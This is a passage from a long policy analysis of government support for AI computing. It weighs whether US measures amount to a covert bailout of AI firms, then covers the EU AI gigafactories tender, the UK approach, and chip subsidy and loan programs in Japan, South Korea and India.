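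By Block's definition, as The Nation presents it, the permitting law does not look like a bailout. The definition requires a business in distress, and the bill was introduced a month before the sell-off, when AI companies were still raising very large sums. No one hid the benefit to data centers, which the coalition's letter mentions. A permit also does little for a company that cannot pay its debts. If an AI developer fails because it has too few customers, getting a power line sooner will not bring in more, and the extra computing capacity could push its prices down.

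The savings-and-loan crisis shows what a real covert bailout can look like. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders use lenient accounting rules and stay open. The lenders kept taking government-insured deposits, and the final cost to taxpayers grew. The permitting law has no similar effect on a failing AI company.

The other measures fit Block's idea of a covert bailout somewhat better. The SEC letter is specific to data centers, but it came out in July, before the sell-off, and its effect is probably small. Limits on cybersecurity liability could reduce what a developer owes after its models are involved in a damaging hack, and the White House asked for them while AI shares were falling. That request is the closest match, but its stated purpose was to update old rules, and agencies would still have to act on it.

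Most of these measures are better described as subsidies or favorable regulation than as bailouts. But Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's underlying concern is reasonable. Each measure lets the industry build or borrow a little more, and a larger industry with more debt would be harder for a government to abandon in a crisis.

### The fall in AI shares

The sell-off that began on October 30 continued into November. On November 5, exactly a year after Friar's remark about a federal backstop, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315. That was about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip companies did worse, with an index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua.

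Reuters attributed the fall on November 5 to concerns about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Those concerns matter more for public financing than the share prices do. A company like Alphabet can keep building after its shares fall, but a developer that depends on new investors may not be able to pay its rent.

In 2025 people argued over whether the government should help a growing company borrow more cheaply. The sell-off changed the debate, and by late November 2026 critics were looking for signs that a rescue had already begun. As a result, even an ordinary measure such as a permitting bill drew suspicion, which it might not have done a year earlier.

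Opposition to a bailout comes from both left and right. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wants the federal government to state clearly that it will not tolerate one. In *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, AI Now includes the $1 billion federal loan for the Three Mile Island reactor among the favors the government already does the industry. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has published *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a set of policies for after an AI bubble bursts. On the right, the National Taxpayers Union objects to federal credit programs in general, and Sacks ruled out a bailout when he was Trump's AI adviser.

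Trump's main message during the sell-off was about regulation. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer present his remarks that day as an assurance to AI investors. The remarks may have reassured them, but promising not to regulate a company does not commit the government to paying its debts.

A government could also respond to a developer's failure without protecting its investors. A bankruptcy court could sell the developer's chips and buildings to a competitor while they kept running. If a federal agency relied on the developer's models, the government could lend enough to keep the service going during the bankruptcy, on the condition that it be repaid first. Shareholders would lose everything and lenders would lose part of their money. Committing to this approach in advance would be more credible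 than promising never to intervene, because officials in a crisis would have an alternative to bailing out every investor.

### What bond prices can show about expected rescues

Lenders may expect a rescue despite the denials of 2025. Before 2008, investors lent to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at rates only slightly above the Treasury's, even though the companies stated on their bonds that the government did not guarantee them. The government rescued both companies in September 2008.

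Economists look for this kind of belief in a bond's spread, the extra interest it pays compared with a Treasury security. Ignoring the added return that investors want for bearing risk, the spread should be roughly:

yearly chance of default × share lost in a default × (1 − chance of a rescue)

In these illustrative cases, lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default without a rescue:

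| | Yearly chance of default | Chance of a rescue | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky company, no rescue expected | 4% | 0% | 2.4 points |
| Risky company, rescue possible | 4% | 25% | 1.8 points |
| Safer company, no rescue expected | 3% | 0% | 1.8 points |

The possibility of a rescue lowers the risky company's borrowing cost by 0.6 percentage points, saving it $192 million a year on $32 billion of debt. But its spread is then the same as the safer company's, so a low spread alone doesn't show that investors expect a rescue. A researcher would also need an independent estimate of the company's chance of default, perhaps from its accounts and share price movements.

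Sudden news about government policy offers a better test. Friar suggested a guarantee on November 5, 2025. Sacks publicly ruled out a bailout the next day, and unnamed officials ruled out a backstop on November 7. If lenders had taken Friar seriously, spreads should have fallen after her remark and risen after the denials. In the risky case above, a denial that cut the chance of a rescue from 25 to 10 percent would add 0.36 points to the spread. The test would compare the bonds of OpenAI's partners, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, with those of technology companies that do not depend on OpenAI. The result might still be unclear, because investors were already nervous about an AI bubble that week.

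Credit ratings could give more direct evidence. Rating agencies sometimes publish two ratings for a bank, one with expected government support and one without. If an AI company's rating were also higher with expected support, that would show that at least the agency expected a rescue.

The available spreads show little sign of an implicit guarantee. Morgan Stanley found in an August 2026 note, cited by Almazora, that spreads had widened considerably for large cloud companies and data center companies. Lenders confident of a rescue would have had less reason to demand higher interest. But the bank attributed the widening mainly to the large supply of new bonds, which a rescue would not affect, so it is weak evidence against an implicit guarantee.

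Asset-backed data center bonds did better, with spreads close to their lowest of the year. The large stakes that owners keep in these deals are a simpler explanation for this than confidence in a rescue. The note also predates the autumn sell-off, so spreads from November would be more informative. If shares in a heavily indebted company fell steeply while its bonds hardly moved, that would be consistent with an expected bailout, because rescues often protect lenders and leave shareholders with little.

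The private contracts of 2026 are probably better evidence than these spreads. SB Energy agreed to rent the Ohio campus to OpenAI only if Nvidia guaranteed the lease, and lenders to Anthropic's chip program wanted Broadcom to guarantee most of their money. If SB Energy and the lenders had been confident that Washington would pay, they would have needed either guarantee much less. They might still have expected help in a general collapse, when Nvidia and Broadcom would be in trouble too, but they evidently did not want to rely on it.

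## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union wants private companies to build up to seven large AI computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Its main support is a commitment by the EU and its member states to buy computing time once the sites are running. Sam Altman had suggested purchase commitments, among other instruments, to the US government in 2025. The European Commission describes a €30 billion program, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. The first bidding deadline passed on December 3, 2026.

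### From InvestAI to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the program in Paris in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. She promised €20 billion to support five gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

The Commission then asked companies whether they were interested, without requiring them to commit money. It received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, BeBeez reports, and the companies expected to buy at least three million of the latest chips. That many chips would cost about $180 billion at the price estimated for the original version of Solstice, so the figure reflects enthusiasm more than ability to pay.

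The program also needed a new legal basis. It belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. According to EUbusiness, a change to the EuroHPC regulation was introduced in July 2025. It became law in January 2026. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that the Commission had postponed the tender to early 2026. The tender did not open until July 30, and it covered seven sites instead of five.

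EuroHPC JU already oversees 19 smaller AI factories, which are attached to public supercomputers and give startups and small companies free support. It chose the first seven in December 2024. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips. A gigafactory must eventually have three to four times as much. The larger difference is that private consortia will build, pay for and run the gigafactories, and sell most of the computing time commercially.

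### What the EU buys

The new regulation gave the EU two ways to support a gigafactory, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). It could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The Commission chose to buy time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The winning consortium signs a framework contract and a first purchase contract.
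2. It has up to 18 months to build the first phase with its own money.
3. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the participating states pay for computing time in installments over five years, at prices agreed in advance.
4. If the next EU budget provides more money, they sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

AI gigafactories come in two size classes. The minimum sizes below are in H100 equivalents. Member states must at least match the EU's funding.

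| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU payments in phase 1, per project | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU payments in phase 2, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

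In both phases, the EU's payments also can't exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, networking, racks, their cooling and essential software. The building and running costs don't count.

The consortium owns the site, and its lead member must be under EU control. A public governance body must approve major changes of ownership, but the purchase contract gives the EU no shares or profit. A member state can become an owner separately. For example, Spain's state investment company, SETT, belongs to the consortium led by the telecom company Telefónica.

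As with other purchase commitments, owners and lenders take the loss if a site is never finished, and the public buyers bear the price risk once it opens. Suppose the buyers pay €400 million over five years for a large site's first phase, starting at the market price. If the market price then fell by 23 percent a year, as Berg and Ho's assumed rate of hardware improvement implies, the same computing would have cost about €253 million on the open market. EuroHPC JU expects large discounts in return for the long commitment, and these might cover part of the difference.

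State aid rules, which restrict subsidies that distort competition within the EU, apply to national money above the EU's contribution. EuroHPC JU doesn't attach this condition to national money that matches the EU's contribution, presumably because public buyers who choose a supplier in an open competition are paying for a service rather than giving a subsidy. If the states pledge more than the EU contributes and don't want to buy extra time under the state aid rules, they must reduce their payments to the EU's level.

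The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's policy bank, could provide credit, which the tender does not. It signed a memorandum with the Commission on December 4, 2025. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, the bank will advise consortia on making their projects "bankable" and may also help finance them. It does not appear to have announced a loan for any site. An EIB loan would help more with construction than the purchase commitment does, but would expose the bank to losses if the project failed.

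### How €30 billion becomes €1 billion

The headline figure combines money with very different degrees of certainty. The averages below divide each amount equally among seven sites.

| Money | Total | Average per site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion | €143 million | Firm, up to the 17 percent limit |
| Member states, phase 1 | €1 billion | €143 million | Pledged, but some national budgets were unfinished in November |
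| EU, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion | €571 million | Depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 |
| Member states, phase 2 | About €4 billion | €571 million | Indicative |
| Private investors | €20 billion | €2.9 billion | A target |
| Total | €30 billion | €4.3 billion | |

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed. This is therefore correct for the EU's own money, but national pledges bring the first phase to about €2 billion, a fifth of the €10 billion in public money.

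That €2 billion includes €100 million from France. The French government promised to order that much computing from whichever project wins on French soil, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The amount equals the EU's maximum for a medium site in phase 1. Portugal's offer of up to €200 million, reported in The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), equals the maximum for a large one. France won't need to spend the money if no French site wins. Ten countries want to host a site but there are at most seven places, so the sum of all national pledges would overstate what governments will spend.

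Adding the €10 billion to the €20 billion is also misleading because the two sums pay for different things at different times. A consortium that needs €4.3 billion to build its site must raise all of it, because the public money arrives later, as revenue. The public contracts may, however, make lenders more willing to finance construction.

The 17 percent limit could reduce the public total further. For the EU to pay its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend €29.4 billion on computing equipment. If such equipment is 68 percent of a cluster's cost, as Epoch AI estimates, they would spend about €43 billion altogether. If they spent only €30 billion in total, the EU could pay at most about €3.5 billion, and the member states would match that. The EU's definition of computing equipment is slightly broader than Epoch AI's, so the EU might be able to pay somewhat more.

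### The cost and size of one site

A large gigafactory site must have 100,000 H100 equivalents, although press reports often describe a gigafactory as having at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The H100 is an old chip by late 2026 standards, and a consortium could meet the requirement with about 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The number could be lower still, because EuroHPC JU's conversion formula gives more than a fifth of its weight to 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 gets no credit. Buying 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, the number now planned for Solstice, would cost far more, at almost €16 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate.

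The next table gives estimated costs for three possible large sites. The estimates use Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the chip density of the original Solstice plan and an exchange rate of $1.14 per euro.

| | Minimum number of chips | Minimum power, filled with chips | Large enough for the full EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 100,000 | 240,000 | 410,000 |
| Total cost | €2.1 billion | €5.0 billion | €8.6 billion |
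| Cost of computing equipment | €1.4 billion | €3.4 billion | €5.9 billion |
| Most the EU can pay | €0.24 billion | €0.58 billion | €1.0 billion |
| The same with national matching | €0.49 billion | €1.16 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Size compared with Colossus 2 | 9% | 22% | 37% |

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. This fits the middle column, so EuroHPC JU probably expects consortia to install more than the minimum number of chips. At that size, a large site would receive little more than half of the EU's advertised €1 billion. The average headline sum of €4.3 billion per site would pay for about 0.13 GW of computing.

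If all seven projects met only their minimums, they would have a combined 600,000 H100 equivalents at full size, a little over half of what Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 alone. Their first phases would total 220,000, or a fifth of that projection.

The gigafactories will compare even less well with private sites by the time they open. Under the original timetable, EuroHPC JU would have chosen winners in early 2027, and the consortia would have opened their first phases up to 18 months after signing. A large gigafactory's first phase would have 40,000 H100 equivalents, less than half a percent of the roughly 9 million that the largest private site could have by mid-2028.

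### Whether one developer could use a whole site

The tender gives no developer, such as the French language-model company Mistral, a right to use an entire gigafactory for one training run, but the rules allow it if the consortium agrees. Public buyers can ask for their time in "a single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy work, and EuroHPC JU gives training large foundation models as an example. The consortium has to provide this only on a best-efforts basis, and the two sides must agree on how.

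If the EU pays the full 17 percent, the member states match it and they spread the payments over five years, the public buyers would cover about 21 percent of a site's yearly cost at Epoch AI's prices. If the computing time were sold at cost, they would get the same share of it, equal to the whole machine for 76 days a year. The first contract for a large site reserves 40 percent of the public time for ready-to-use AI services. If later contracts kept that split, 46 days a year would be left for such a training run. The consortium's profit would reduce this further.

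A site with 100,000 H100 equivalents, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 72 days. A public agency that wanted to give Mistral a run of that size would therefore have to save up its computing time for more than a year or persuade the consortium to contribute some of its own. It would also have to turn away almost every other public user in the meantime.

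Mistral could instead rent computing time as a commercial customer. EuroHPC JU lets a gigafactory start with a few large customers if the consortium has a plan to serve more of Europe's AI companies later, so one developer with enough money might rent most of a new site. But the tender doesn't provide that money, and a company that can pay for most of a €5 billion site may be able to finance one without the program.

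Even the whole gigafactory would be too small for a frontier training run by the time it opens. If training runs keep growing at their recent pace, a leading model of mid-2028 will need about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take a site with the equivalent of 100,000 chips about 25 years. A gigafactory could still train smaller models, adapt existing ones or serve them to users. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) promises "large-scale frontier AI training," which is plausible only if a consortium builds a site many times larger than the minimum.

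A consortium building a large project must put at least 75,000 of its 100,000 H100 equivalents at one site, but it can put the rest in another city or country. Splitting a training run across distant sites is harder than using one cluster.

### The bidders and the missed deadlines

Two of the better-documented groups plan sites well above the minimum:

- **Móra la Nova, Spain.** Lockwood describes a €4 billion project that starts at 54 megawatts and could grow to 179. Telefónica would contribute 10 to 15 percent of the capital. The other members include the construction group ACS and the state investor SETT.
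- **AION, France.** The cloud company Scaleway leads this group, which also includes the chip designer SiPearl and the AI company Hugging Face. Its eventual goal is 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, though in several clusters.

At 288,000 H100 equivalents, AION would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's computing power. But France has signed up for a medium site, so the EU would pay AION at most €500 million. At Epoch AI's price, 200 megawatts of computing would cost about €6.7 billion. With an equal French share, the maximum public purchase would be €1 billion, or 15 percent of that cost.

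The Portuguese plan, led by the state development bank Banco Português de Fomento, is for Sines, a port with undersea cables and a good power supply. Lockwood lists Spain and Portugal as partners in the Telefónica project, so Sines might be a second site in a joint bid or the subject of a separate bid. Germany, Italy and Greece have also signed up to host large sites. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and Poland are competing with France for the medium-sized ones.

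EuroHPC JU originally set a November 12 deadline for all bids. In October the Commission moved it to December 3 because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since the deadline was still three weeks away and groups often submit large bids at the last moment. The extension suggests some groups were not ready.

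On November 5, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites again, to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It kept the December 3 deadline for large sites and told anyone who had already bid to resubmit (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). By December 5, EuroHPC JU had apparently not announced how many bids it received for large sites.

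Eight months earlier, in a letter of March 2026, the European AI Forum had warned that the short timetable would be difficult for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets (EAIF 2026). The Council of the EU (2025) had clarified in its draft of the new rules that governments could in principle use leftover EU recovery funds. But the deadline for those funds was August 2026, and the tender opened only at the end of July.

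### The case for the program

The Commission's main argument for the gigafactories is the EU's dependence on foreign companies. It says that non-EU countries supply more than 80 percent of the EU's key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). European leaders worry that a foreign government could use this dependence against them (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). A site in Europe under European management would be harder for another government to shut off or search.

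The second argument is that Europe lacks private capital for AI. According to a 2025 US Federal Reserve assessment cited by the Associated Press, the United States receives by far the largest share of private AI investment. This makes the case for public money stronger in Europe than in the United States.

A purchase commitment does rather little to relieve a shortage of capital, though. In the first phase of a large site, the maximum public payment is €80 million a year for five years. At 5 percent interest, that would support a loan of about €350 million, before subtracting the cost of running the public share of the machine. The consortium would still need investors to fund most of the project. The commitment is more useful as a first contract that might persuade other customers to sign.

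### Criticisms and replies

Open Future, a European digital policy group, questions whether there will be enough European customers. The public share is small, and the tender allows the largest American cloud companies to take much of the rest. These companies' services inside a gigafactory may be exempt from some of the rules on European control. Open Future argues that the program could come to rely on the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. EAIF had asked the Commission to reserve capacity for Europeans and admit others only with prior approval.

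EuroHPC JU has partly addressed concerns about foreign access and a narrow customer base. Consortia must screen all users, including the customers of an American cloud company, and a public body must approve foreign access that raises security concerns. Bidders must also explain how they will broaden their customer base. Private owners would bear most of the cost of an empty site, so weak demand is more likely to result in too few bids than in empty sites. That would delay the programme but lose little public money.

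Most of the equipment spending will go to American chip designers, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. It wants gigafactories to run mainly European software within four years of opening, and encourages them to add European chips in the second phase if these are competitive. That would reduce dependence on American suppliers slowly, if at all. Buying American hardware still serves part of the purpose, because a chip already in Portugal is much safer from a foreign export ban than one a European company rents in Texas.

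Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report that the Associated Press cites. High power prices matter less for a training cluster than for most heavy industry. In Epoch AI's model, doubling the price of power would raise a site's yearly cost by about 7 percent, and tripling it by 14 percent. A European site could probably stay in business with those added costs if its customers valued the location, but it would struggle to compete on price alone.

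The most serious criticism, for frontier training, is that the program spreads its money over too many sites. Spending the full €30 billion on one site would buy about 0.9 GW of computing capacity, or roughly 1.4 million H100 equivalents, somewhat more than Colossus 2. Seven sites of equal cost would have about 200,000 each. Concentrating the money would be politically difficult because national governments pay half of the public share, and France has tied its pledge to a site in France. Several smaller sites are also easier to connect to the grid and closer to more users. These are good reasons to build a network for companies and researchers, but they don't help anyone who wants to train the largest model.

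Bureaucracy is another concern. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told Portuguese media that it was what worried German investors about Sines, The Portugal Brief reports. The tender runs to more than 130 pages, and bidders must describe a second phase whose public funding nobody can yet promise. Some of this is hard to avoid when governments commit to buying from private companies for five years, but every extra month makes a gigafactory less competitive with private clusters.

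### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom separates public computing from support for private data centers. The government paid for Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, less than a quarter of JUPITER's computing power. It has also promised to expand public research computing 20-fold by 2030. For private data centers, it designates AI growth zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections but generally pay for the buildings and chips themselves. This is closer to the US Energy Department's land program than to the gigafactories. British companies can also join a gigafactory consortium, but the site has to be in the EU.

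## Public computing programs in Japan, South Korea and India

Japan, South Korea and India each pay part of the cost of AI chips installed at home, and private companies pay the rest. Japan gives grants to cloud companies that buy chips. South Korea buys chips, invests in private projects and lends to them. In India, private companies buy the chips and the government pays part of the hourly price of using them. South Korea's program is the largest. It also shows how much contract terms matter, because two tenders for a national computing center drew no bidders before the government rewrote the conditions.

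| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What public money pays for | A third to a half of the cost of cloud companies' supercomputers | Chips, plus shares in data center projects and loans to them | Part of the price of each chip-hour |
| Amount committed | Up to ¥114.6 billion ($0.7 billion) in 2024 | About 3.6 trillion won ($2.7 billion) for chips in 2025 and 2026; about 1.7 trillion won ($1.3 billion) of approved loans and shares | ₹103 billion ($1.2 billion) for the whole program, including more than chips |
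| Who bears the loss if a project fails | The state loses its grant; the company loses the rest | The state for chips it buys; owners first, then lenders, for private projects | Mostly the private chip owners |
| What the state gets | At least three years of access for AI developers | Computing time, interest and some shares | Cheap computing for approved users |
| Could it serve a frontier training run? | No | No | No |

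### Japan's grants to cloud companies

In April and May 2024, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved subsidies for six supercomputer projects under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which lets the government support the supply of products it considers critical, including cloud services. The first five projects could receive up to ¥72.5 billion in total, according to the OECD, including ¥50.1 billion for the cloud company Sakura Internet and ¥10.24 billion for the telecom company KDDI. METI then added up to ¥42.1 billion to help SoftBank's telecom company buy Nvidia chips, Arab News Japan reports. Sakura and SoftBank together account for 80 percent of the maximum funding for the six projects.

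METI pays up to half of each investment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Japanese government to fund new AI supercomputer*. The Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs* puts the share at about a third to a half. At those rates, the ¥114.6 billion would support investments of ¥229 billion to ¥344 billion, or about $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion.

In return, the companies must let generative AI developers use the machines for at least three years, according to Economy Middle East's *Japan to commit to build supercomputers for domestic AI development*. Then-minister Ken Saito said SoftBank's machine would be open to "a wide variety of AI developers" (METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024)). The condition does not give the government a share of the profits. The three-year minimum is also about as long as the chips would last in Epoch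 AI's short case, so a company could meet it and still leave developers without modern machines afterward.

METI also subsidizes customers through a program called GENIAC, in which it and a state research agency help model developers pay for computing. In June 2026 they chose another 16 projects (METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026)). A developer could therefore use the subsidy to rent chips that the government had already helped to buy. The government is also becoming a customer itself, with a trial of five Japanese companies' models in its own AI system, partly on Sakura's cloud (Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*).

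In December 2025, METI was reportedly planning to give about ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) over five years to a new company, with SoftBank among its backers, to develop a single domestic model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That would be almost nine times the 2024 chip subsidies, but only a fifth of what Japan has promised for gas plants in Ohio. At Epoch AI's price, even the full sum would buy a training cluster of only about 0.17 GW.

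### South Korea's tenders without bidders

South Korea's government sought private partners to co-own a new company that would build and run a National AI Computing Center, at a cost of about 2.5 trillion won ($1.9 billion). Large firms such as Naver and Kakao attended the briefing, but none had applied by the end of May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. The science ministry reopened bidding in June on the same terms and again received no bids (The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*).

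Companies objected most to a buy-back clause. If the joint company closed, they would have to buy the government's shares at the original price plus interest. An industry official told Bizhankook that this could force a company to pay far more than the shares were worth, and that such public-private projects often earn little. Companies also doubted there would be enough long-term demand, and some wanted to see what a new president would do.

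In September 2025, the ministry opened a third tender with different terms, which The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* describes:

| Term | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of the company | 51% | Below 30% |
| Companies must buy back the state's shares | Yes, with interest | No |
| Korean-designed AI chips | Half of all chips by 2030 | No quota |
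| Tax credit for investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The ministry also let the companies choose their services and prices, offered up to 2.5 trillion won of loans through state-owned policy banks, and promised to use the center for public AI projects. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, led the only bid. Its partners include Naver Cloud, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the telecom company KT.

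### What the buy-back clause would have cost

To see why the clause mattered so much, suppose the joint company starts with 400 billion won of equity and closes after five years. Under the first terms, the state puts in 204 billion won and the companies put in 196 billion won. The state can demand its money back with 4 percent interest a year, a total of 248 billion won.

Under the revised terms, the companies put in 284 billion won and the state 116 billion won, the amounts they later agreed on. In the example, all the state's shares are preferred, so the state gets its 116 billion won back before the companies receive anything. If the project does well, each side takes its percentage of the total. The table gives each side's profit or loss in billions of won.

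| Value of the equity after five years | Companies, first terms | State, first terms | Companies, revised terms | State, revised terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | +98 | +102 | +142 | +58 |
| 400 | −44 | +44 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −244 | +44 | −200 | 0 |
| 0 | −444 | +44 | −284 | −116 |

Under the first terms, the private companies backstopped the government. They could lose more than twice what they had invested, while the state would make a profit even if the center became worthless. Under the revised terms, a shareholder can lose only its own stake.

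The revised terms still protect the state quite well. If the equity loses half its value, the companies lose 200 billion won and the state loses nothing. The companies also put in more than the roughly 200 billion won the first tender required. Evidently they were willing to risk a larger sum as long as they knew their maximum loss and controlled the business.

The larger tax credit may have mattered just as much. If 2 trillion won of spending qualified, and the rate for a large company rose from 1 percent to 15 percent, the change would be worth 280 billion won, almost as much as the companies' entire stake, although they would need enough taxable profit to use the credit.

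Demand was also growing. At the groundbreaking in August 2026, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said people had worried about the profitability of AI data centers when the project began, but that the mood had completely reversed (한 (2026), in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*). The Korean tenders therefore don't show how much the buy-back clause alone deterred bidders, but they suggest that a government can't attract private money by sharing a project's costs if it leaves investors with all the risk. Even the better terms attracted only one bid, so the ministry had no rival offer to compare it with.

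### The center's shares and loans

The center will have 15,000 AI chips, some of them Korean-designed, and a 40-megawatt power connection. It should open in 2028. In 2027, Samsung SDS will provide some computing from its own data center.

According to Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get public growth fund investment*, private investors supply 284 billion won of the 400 billion won in equity, the national budget 80 billion won, and two public investment funds 18 billion won each. The public share is 29 percent, just under the new limit.

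The state could lose far more on the loans than on the shares. The center needs to borrow about 2.1 trillion won, 84 percent of its cost. If it failed and a forced sale recovered 1.25 trillion won, half the cost, the shareholders would lose everything and the lenders would lose 850 billion won. If policy banks had made all the loans, their loss would be more than seven times the public stake in the company.

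Those loans do not appear to have closed. When construction began, the ministry still planned to help the center find customers and money (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*).

### The plan for 260,000 chips

The computing center is a small part of South Korea's plan to acquire about 260,000 Nvidia chips, which the government announced at an international summit in October 2025. The state would buy 50,000. Private companies would buy the other 210,000, with 60,000 going to Naver and 50,000 each to SK Telecom, Hyundai and Samsung.

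The science ministry told Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker, that it had arrived at the private 81 percent by adding up the companies' own announcements and had no agreements with them (한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*). SK Telecom expects to start service in 2029, while Hyundai is still working out the details. The ministry has a target date (2028) only for the state's 50,000 chips.

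The ministry says it has already secured about 35,000 of those, but it counts chips when it signs a contract. It also converts newer chips into a larger number of older ones. The actual number under contract is about 32,000, and fewer than half of these were in service in October 2026:

| Status in October 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|
| In service | 13,100 |
| For the country's sixth national supercomputer, being installed | 8,500 |
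| From the 2026 purchase, delivered and being installed | 2,600 |
| From the 2026 purchase, not yet delivered | 7,100 |

For the 2026 purchase, the government agreed to pay about 2.08 trillion won ($1.6 billion) for 9,704 chips. Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the smaller company Elice Group will install and operate them (최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The government paid half the money in July, but only 27 percent of the chips had arrived by October 8. It therefore bears some risk that a supplier delivers late or fails, although it is withholding the other half until it has checked the installation.

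Newer chips also cost much more. The government paid about 115 million won per chip in 2025, including installation, and 214 million won in 2026. The 2027 budget proposal includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, or 385 million won ($289,000) each. Each Vera Rubin can do several times as much work as an older chip, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much computing power the state is buying.

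Choi argued that competitiveness depends on when chips arrive and how quickly people use them, and the usage figures support him. Researchers and companies used only 27 percent of the available time on the government's share of the chips in March 2026 and 52 percent in September. The ministry replied that even experienced users reach only 50 to 60 percent. If that is the practical limit, the 2025 chips are now used about as much as the state can expect, but reaching that level took almost a year from the purchase contract.

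### Public loans for chips

In December 2025, South Korea also launched a National Growth Fund, which plans to provide 150 trillion won ($113 billion) over five years to industries such as semiconductors, batteries and AI (Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025)). By late November 2026, it had approved 28.3 trillion won, mostly for industries other than AI.

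In April, the fund and a policy bank approved a 400 billion won loan for Naver to expand a data center and buy servers with AI chips. The five-year loan covers 43 percent of the project's cost, at an interest rate between 3 and 4 percent (최 (2026), in *AI데이터센터, 10월부터 정책금융 '별도 품목' 분리⋯냉각·전력설비도 포함*).

A deal for Hyundai in November comes closer to what OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested in 2025, when she spoke of public support for borrowing against chips. A new Hyundai company will buy about 20,000 AI chips and lease them to the group's carmakers for work on self-driving cars and robots. 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, gives the sources of its 2.2 trillion won ($1.7 billion):

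| Source | Shares | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| State fund | 216 billion won | 1,000 billion won |
| Hyundai companies | 225 billion won | None |
| Private lenders | None | 763 billion won |

The state supplies 55 percent of the money, and debt finances 80 percent of the cost. If the company paid only interest for three years and then defaulted, when chips with a six-year life had lost half their value, the lenders would be about 660 billion won short. If they split that loss in proportion to their loans, the state fund would lose about 375 billion won on its loan and all 216 billion won of its shares.

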